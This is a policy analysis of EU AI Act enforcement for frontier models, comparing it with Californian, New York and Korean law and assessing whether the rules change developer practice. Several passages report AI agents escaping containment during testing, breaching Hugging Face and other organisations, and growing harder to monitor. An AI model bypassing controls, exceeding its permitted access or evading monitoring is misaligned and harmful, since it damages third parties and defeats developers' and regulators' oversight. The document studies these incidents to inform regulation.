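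The Commission may struggle to find suitable experts because it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often work with the companies that develop them. For example, METR and Apollo Research began assessments inside OpenAI in November 2026. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the provider can object to the appointment. The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a call for applications.

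The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 yet.

### Required measures, withdrawal and urgent orders

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but these requests are effectively orders because a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission can require a provider to comply with Article 53, on documentation, copyright and training data, or Article 54, on representatives, but this part of Article 93 does not mention Article 55. If a provider's security were too weak to protect its model's weights, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55. To order specific improvements, however, the Commission would normally have to evaluate the model first and find serious grounds for concern.

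The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act does not expressly require an evaluation first. These measures would work well against a model that customers reach through the provider's servers, but poorly against one whose weights people have already downloaded.

The Commission's implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. It can do so on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that Parliament and the Council had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to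 do so quickly.

Providers have the procedural rights set out in the EU's general law on product checks, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). These include the right to written reasons for a decision and, unless the matter is urgent, the right to comment before it is made.

### Fines and the provider's rights

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine. A provider can be liable if it intentionally or negligently:

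- breaches the rules
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it wrongly, incompletely or misleadingly
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has required
- refuses access for an evaluation

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the first figure applies:

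3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. However, the Commission must keep each fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also take account of the provider's commitments under the Code.

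Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", which normally build up for each day a company fails to comply. But the article sets no rate or conditions for them, so it is doubtful whether the Commission can impose them.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file but may not share it with the provider.

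The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. The five years start again whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a breach ends in March 2027 and the AI Office sends the provider a request in March 2030, the Commission has until March 2035. Further requests could extend the deadline only to March 2037.

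### What the AI Omnibus added

The AI Omnibus, which Parliament adopted in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, mainly changed who supervises AI systems. Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the model inside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office is now the only supervisor of these systems, and of systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer.

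If company A launches a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office will supervise both the tool and the model. An Italian authority will supervise company B's tool, which uses the same model, because company B didn't make the model. National authorities also remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise go to the AI Office, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Office has also gained responsibility for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the underlying model.

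This prevents 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about one chatbot, but it also reduces their influence. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The Office must notify a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market, but it does not need the authority's consent.

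The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers to investigate these systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The Office can also make a company that has broken the rules pay for the investigation.

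Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable power to inspect a company's premises because of its model. The AI Office may still be able to use evidence from one type of case in the other, because it can use the information for the purposes of the whole Act. If officials inspected company A's Dublin office over its chatbot and found records of poor safety testing, they could probably use those records in a case about the model. They could not inspect its California headquarters in either type of case.

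The Omnibus left the AI Office within the Commission. In slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argued that the Office did not need to become a separate agency, because the Commission already enforces competition law and other digital laws. The comparison is fair, but this arrangement means that the institution that negotiates with the US over trade also decides whether to fine American developers.

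### How many people do the work

Staff counts for the AI Office differ because they cover different groups. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

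The two smaller figures probably describe the same unit, and a few departures or a different way of counting could explain the gap. The larger figure includes AI Office staff with other tasks, such as supporting innovation and supervising AI systems. The best estimate is therefore that about 40 specialists examine the most capable models, although lawyers elsewhere in the Office presumably work on the same cases.

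That is a small team for the job. In August alone, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and questioned the leading developers about security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), says the Omnibus commits the Commission to giving the Office adequate staff and money, but it gives no number. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

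### The first cases

The first cases followed two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations while Anthropic was testing it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that in one set, the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stopped people or AI from stealing the models, how much access outside evaluators had, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. Some developers received no such request because the Office had already been in close contact with them. The other set covered copyright.

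In October, it emerged that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how they had changed their risk assessments and security since the incidents, and asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

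On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later. No later step has become public.

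Opening proceedings would formally start a process that can end in a fine. It would not mean that the Commission had found a breach, and the Commission can close the case if it finds no grounds for a fine. It would also change little about how the Commission could investigate, since it can already request information and test models. But it would show that the Commission was prepared to argue that the Act covers what happened.

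### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped model

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, so the companies have an obvious defence.

The Commission official who spoke to Euronews said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, the William Fry partner who thinks the Act does not cover testing, replied that the law "never envisaged" escapes of this kind. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

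The Act's text supports Scannell on this point. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(1) applies the model rules to providers that place a model on the EU market. A model that breaks into a company's servers may do a lot of damage, but its developer has not supplied it to anybody. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2's rule on output used in the EU covers only AI systems.

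The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission much either. The escaped models were acting in the real world, but their developers had meant to test them in isolation.

The comparison with a virus is a good reason to hold somebody responsible, but not to apply this law. Other laws may cover the damage. For example, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

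The Commission has a better argument in its guidelines. Suppose company A has sold a model in the EU since 2025 and is testing an upgraded version when that version escapes. If both versions come from one pre-training run, the guidelines treat them as a single model that is already on the market. The exemption for work before release would no longer apply, and company A would have to manage the risks of its tests under Article 55, even if the escaped version had affected nobody in the EU.

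Company A could reply that the upgrade was a different model that it had not yet released, and a court might agree. Still, the Commission's reading is reasonable, because under Company A's reading a developer could sell one version of a model while testing a more dangerous one without any duties under the Act.

The argument is weaker if the escaped model comes from a new pre-training run and no version of it is on sale. The Commission could point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and that its guidelines expect providers to manage those risks from the start of the main training run. If company A later released the model in the EU, the Commission could argue that these duties had applied throughout. But this would leave developers of the most capable models with very little of the exemption. If company A never released the model in the EU, it is hard to see how the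 duties could apply.

The summer's cases may therefore depend on facts that are not public. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. But Stan identified one of OpenAI's two models as Sol, the company's flagship. Outsiders do not know whether Sol shared a pre-training run with a model already on sale in Europe. The same question arises for Anthropic's model.

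Bloomberg's sources described the possible breach as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is closer to the lifecycle argument than to the one the official gave Euronews. The Commission would be wise to rely on the lifecycle argument, because to impose a fine it must show that a company acted intentionally or negligently. It published its view of a model's lifecycle in July 2025, a year before the incidents became public, so OpenAI and Anthropic had fair warning. The argument about effects on the EU market became public only in October 2026, after the incidents.

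The Commission can keep asking questions without settling any of this, because both companies have other models on the EU market. How they contain a model during testing is relevant to whether they properly manage the risks of those models.

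## Complying with EU, California and other frontier AI rules together

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same models in Europe, the United States and South Korea, so they have to follow several frontier AI laws at once. These laws require many of the same documents, but they differ in which models they cover, what information must be made public and what regulators can do.

### The laws as they stand in December 2026

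California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

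New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so some details may change. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

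South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. By then, the EU's safety duties for frontier AI had applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks. South Korea's were the first set by a country, although officials called them a world first, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Under the Act, companies whose systems took at least 10^26 FLOP to train may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life (Cooley, 2026). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

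The US government opposes many state AI laws but does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The Justice Department's first case was against Colorado's AI law. xAI sued Colorado in April, the department joined the case two weeks later, and a court blocked the law within days (Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026)). A draft bill in the House of Representatives would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

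The table compares the four regimes' rules for the most capable models. The EU column includes commitments in the Code of Practice.

| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation; no revenue test | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | At least 10^26 FLOP |
| Risks covered | Four specified risks, plus any other systemic risk | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion | Largely the same as California | Risks across the system's life |
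| What developers publish | Training-data summary; summaries of safety documents only where necessary | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety framework and other risk documents | No safety report |
| What goes only to the regulator | Full framework, Model Report, incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Results of the safety measures |
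| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | None fixed in the Act |
| External evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Optional | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | EU directive; AI Office channel | Protection for staff who handle safety risks; anonymous internal channel | No rules in the Act | No rules in the Act |
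| Regulator's powers | Demand information; test, restrict or withdraw the model; fine | Attorney General can sue | New office writes rules; Attorney General can seek penalties | Ministry can investigate and order corrections |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

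The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American and Korean ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because many developers keep their compute secret. Mistral's Large 4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold but far below the others.

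A developer may also need to calculate two compute totals for one model. California counts compute from the original training run and from later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definition does not mention compute used to generate private synthetic data, but the EU counts it.

### Published promises and duties of substance

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

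Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can take over more than 20 of 100 simulated networks, and the company releases one that takes over 30. California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If the framework had set the limit at 60, the release would have complied with it. The AI Office could object in either case, because Article 55 requires the company to reduce the risk whatever limit it sets, and the company has to justify that limit in confidential documents. The AI Office could also test the model and restrict it.

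Company A could also change its Californian framework, but it would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could raise the limit on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and tell the public about the new limit on 31 March. Under the Code, it would have to send the updated framework to the AI Office within five business days, but it might never have to tell the public.

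The Californian approach has the advantage of letting outsiders check a developer's conduct against its promises. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. No penalty seems to have followed, but the group could not have made such a detailed accusation if only the AI Office had seen OpenAI's framework.

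California's law is also clearer than the EU's about models that a company has not released. A developer's framework must cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. In the EU, the extent to which the rules apply before a model is on the market is still disputed.

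### Which documents a developer can reuse

A developer such as OpenAI can use most of its safety work in both places, but it can't simply file the same documents.

The frameworks a company writes for the EU and California overlap heavily, since both describe risk thresholds, safeguards, security and internal responsibility. The EU framework must also cover harmful manipulation and estimate when the company's models will reach the next risk tier. The Californian framework must be public, although the company can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

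Publishing the full EU framework in California would save a company work but create a legal risk. California can enforce everything in the framework a company publishes there, so a company that included its EU commitments could have to pay up to $1 million each time it violated one. A cautious lawyer would keep the public version short and put the additional commitments in the confidential version.

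A company can use material from its EU Model Report in California's transparency report, which summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. California accepts this information as part of a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model. The Californian report is due by launch, but a company acting in good faith can send the full EU report up to 15 business days later. It may therefore have to finish the Californian summary before the full EU report is complete.

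California requires an incident report to give only the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it qualifies. An EU incident report contains most of this, but the company has to explain separately why the incident qualifies under California law, because the two laws define incidents differently.

### The Hugging Face breach under both laws

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the definitions matter. According to the Californian complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

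OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI notified the European Commission, but Californian officials considered the breach below the state's reporting threshold. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and there is no sign of any of those in this case. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach may not fit that definition either, because a model can bypass controls without deceiving anyone.

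OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July at the latest, when it announced the incident. If every law had been in force and had covered the breach, the deadlines would have been:

- New York: Friday 24 July
- EU: Sunday 26 July, under the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches
- California: Wednesday 5 August

Which deadline comes first depends on the incident. If the agents had attacked a hospital, injured a patient and put others in immediate danger, California and New York would both have required a report within 24 hours, before any EU deadline. A company subject to all three sets of rules should therefore prepare to send a first report within a day and add details later.

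California still acted faster than the EU, using older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The AI Office had not opened formal proceedings by early December.

The lawsuit reportedly claims unfair competition and public nuisance, but not a separate breach of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

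The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, though a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. More importantly, he wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. SB 53 gives no state agency the power to order such changes, so Bonta has to persuade a judge. The AI Office can order changes itself after evaluating a model, if the EU rules cover the case.

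Both regulators depend on what the company tells them. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not filed a formal report with the AI Office on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

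### Shared frameworks without mutual recognition

Developers have mostly written separate documents for separate laws, based on the same internal policies. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the EU. A 2025 study by Oxford University researchers, cited by CSIS, found that companies' public frameworks had much in common with the Code's safety chapter.

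Compliance with one regime in the table does not appear to count as compliance with any other. SB 53 comes closest to allowing this, because California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated rules then counts as meeting California's reporting duty, but breaches SB 53 if it breaks them. This option does not cover foreign law, so an incident report to the AI Office cannot replace one to California. In the EU, a provider could offer its Californian documents as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office does not have to find them sufficient.

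### Whether the stricter or the weaker rule wins

CSIS sees a consensus forming around four measures: a safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction and publishing some information. It doubts that other governments simply copied the EU. Many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, before helping lead the drafting of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code's transparency chapter and the expert report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

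If the rules converged, compliance would be cheaper and standards could rise. A developer that has to test whether its model can help build a biological weapon has little reason to run a weak test for California and a thorough one for the EU. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

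The opposite view is that the laws are converging on whatever companies will tolerate. Californian legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation from SB 53 before passing it, and New York removed the same requirement from the RAISE Act, along with whistleblower protections. CSIS itself calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator". It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of AI companies, in which only three of seven reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

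Illinois, however, kept mandatory outside evaluation in its law. A developer that operates there and follows the EU Code has to hire outside evaluators, regardless of what California and New York decided.

Companies will probably follow the stricter rule where several laws require the same kind of test, as with weapons and cyberattacks, because one good test can satisfy them all. They are more likely to follow the weaker rule where only the EU has a requirement, as with harmful manipulation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published risk tiers for manipulation, and no American regulator can penalise them under these laws for leaving it out. How much the public learns may also depend on California's rules, since the EU lets companies keep most of their safety documents confidential.

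## Testing whether the rules change what frontier developers do

The duties on models with systemic risk have applied for 16 months, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them for four. Three things would count as evidence that they constrain frontier developers:

- A company started or changed a practice because of the rules.
- A company altered or delayed a release, for safety reasons, because of the rules.
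- The AI Office learned something it would not otherwise have known.

It is hard to show that the EU rules caused a change in what frontier developers do. Developers were already testing their models before the EU required it, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the incidents of the summer gave companies their own reasons to be more careful. The most convincing evidence would be a safeguard that a company uses only in the EU, or a practice that began just before an EU deadline and that no other law required.

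No published study appears to compare companies' practices with the Code's measures before and after August 2025. The available studies ask slightly different questions.

### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the 12 frameworks that companies published after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

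These scores are a useful baseline, but they do not measure compliance with the Code, because they use different criteria and rate promises rather than conduct. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The Code requires open-ended testing and calls for independent assurance, which is more than most companies had publicly promised.

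*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments in the frameworks through 12 revisions by seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. The revised version replaced those years with "historical rates" and dropped the 2x figure, though the company's announcement described its thresholds as sharper.

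Where companies explained their revisions, a reader could not properly identify 64% of the material changes from the explanation, or 30% on a more lenient count. In revisions before January 2026, 78% of changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72% in later revisions. The difference means little because the first group has only three revisions and the second has five. Zhu also chose the date because of California's law, not the EU's.

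Zhu's counts for revisions published in 2026 also allow a rough comparison between signatories of the Code and Meta, which refused to sign:

| Company | Position on the Code | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, through Google | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Microsoft | Signed | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | 24 | 10 | 10 |
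| Meta | Did not sign | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Meta, which did not sign the Code, added more commitments than the other four companies combined. We would expect the opposite if signing strengthened a company's public promises. But Meta also has to comply with Californian law, and signatories may have put their detailed commitments in the confidential frameworks they send to the AI Office. Anthropic, for instance, moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Zhu found few such moves, but outsiders cannot check whether commitments were moved to the confidential frameworks.

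Another weakness of the study is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The broad finding that frameworks have weakened is probably sound, since different models reached similar results, but the exact percentages are less certain.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication to their frameworks in 2025. Experts were writing the EU's Code of Practice that year, and its list of specified risks includes manipulation and loss of control. The Code may have influenced these additions, but the companies could also have been responding to the same research as the experts.

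Independent ratings from the summer of 2026 are no more encouraging. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and that Anthropic led five of the six categories. The same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Both reports came out a month before enforcement began, so they cannot show its effect. The index also covers matters outside the Code, such as military use.

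### External evaluation and security

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the Code as an emerging reason for companies to use outside evaluators more consistently. Without such a requirement, developers decide whether to allow outside evaluation and largely set its terms. Evaluators need developers' cooperation to test the next model, so they may feel pressure to soften their findings. The Code's rules on independence and access address some of these problems, but its exception for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators matters more while such evaluators are scarce.

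Companies have recently given outsiders more access, but there is little sign that the Code was the main reason. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. This did not necessarily breach the Code, which does not require companies to use any particular evaluator. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November. The Code had not changed in the days before Anthropic's commitment, so something else probably prompted it.

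There is even less public evidence on security, because companies keep their detailed plans confidential. OpenAI changed how it contains its models after some escaped in the summer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. The escapes explain this change in practice better than the Code does. The AI Office may have learned something new from the questions it asked in August about model theft, but it still has to decide whether to believe the answers.

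### Release decisions

OpenAI has changed its plans for safety reasons at least twice since enforcement began. It strengthened Astra's safeguards under its own Preparedness Framework, whose first version predates the AI Act. Then, from 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

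A sceptic would attribute all this to OpenAI's own policy and its embarrassment over the summer's incidents. Regulators may have added to the pressure, since the AI Office had sent its first formal requests in August and California opened an investigation in September. But OpenAI has not publicly attributed the pause to either regulator, and nobody has reported that it changed a release after the AI Office objected.

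The rules also did not prevent a release that many safety researchers would question. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model, relying mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended). The Code allows such a release if the company can justify the remaining risk to the AI Office.

Limited access to models in Europe is not good evidence that the rules constrain developers either. For example, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) discusses a loss of access that was caused by the US order in June, not by the AI Act.

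### Incident disclosure

OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that the AI Office receives information because of the rules, since California's law apparently did not require a report. But OpenAI also announced the breach publicly. How much the AI Office gained depends on what else the notification contained, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office has disclosed.

The RubyGems incident suggests the opposite. Independent researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv wrote a week later that the company had not filed a formal report with the AI Office.

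At that point, OpenAI had not reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki either. It later filed a report, probably after the incident became public. A late report can still be useful, but in that case the AI Office would not have needed the rules to learn of the incident.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework to speed up reporting. The rules may have prompted this, as the Commission had publicly warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously. But other events could explain the timing just as well. Researchers had exposed the RubyGems incident five days earlier, and the leaders of several frontier developers had just agreed to do more on safety after Amodei called for better standards.

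### Whether the rules add anything to existing practice

Most of the evidence that the rules are beginning to work consists of documents. Signatories now send the AI Office safety frameworks and Model Reports, and OpenAI wrote a governance framework specifically for the EU. The summaries of training data are the clearest sign of an effect, because they follow an EU template and most large developers published none until enforcement was close.

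*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found a smaller effect. The researchers thought the Code had come out too recently to change how much companies disclosed, but found that it had influenced what the disclosures contained. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the index and also helped write the Code, so he had some reason to want the Code to look influential. This makes the finding of no effect on the amount of disclosure more credible.

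The main objection is that the rules largely require what leading developers already did. Several had published frameworks since 2023, and many of these included dangerous-capability tests and adversarial testing. The Oxford study supports this view because it found much in common between companies' frameworks and the Code. Objectors conclude that the safety chapter gave the best developers extra paperwork but changed little about what they do.

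But companies can weaken their voluntary commitments, and if they do so as often as Zhu found, a rule that only holds them to last year's promises is still useful. The Code also goes beyond what some companies do. For example, OpenAI's public framework has no risk tiers for harmful manipulation. If OpenAI adds them after the AI Office objects, that would be strong evidence that the rules constrain it. If it still has none in a year and the AI Office has not acted, the objectors' case will be much stronger.

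Voluntary promises will make later changes harder to attribute. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and promised mechanisms for shutting models down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, said that the pledge lacked effective enforcement. If these companies improve their shutdown procedures, the Code, the Paris Call and the summer's incidents could all be partly responsible.

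### Whether the AI Office can check what companies declare

In November 2026, the policy organisations The Future Society and Pour Demain joined CeSIA in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also supported it. According to Uuk, they argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically during the year, because the latest models had gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems had attacked European IT systems. They made three demands:

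- The Commission should fully enforce the Act and the Code, following up its requests for information with evaluations, withdrawals from the market and fines if necessary.
- The EU should build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for instance about compute and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.
- The EU should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

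The second demand addresses the most serious weakness, which is that companies decide how to test their models, what the results mean and what to put in the report. For example, Martino Lena points out that when Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. That choice was cautious, but a company that counted refusals as failures could make the same model look much less dangerous, and a reader who saw only the final score would not know why.

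The AI Office can catch some false declarations by comparing documents. Suppose a company declares that it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, just below the systemic-risk threshold, but its documentation says that training used 8,600 megawatt-hours of electricity. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, the training took about 5.7 million chip-hours. If each chip actually performed 10^15 operations a second, the total is:

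(5.7 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than twice the declared figure, so the AI Office should ask for an explanation. But the company also supplied the energy figure, so the Office would need independent evidence, such as electricity bills or a cloud supplier's records, to be confident in the result.

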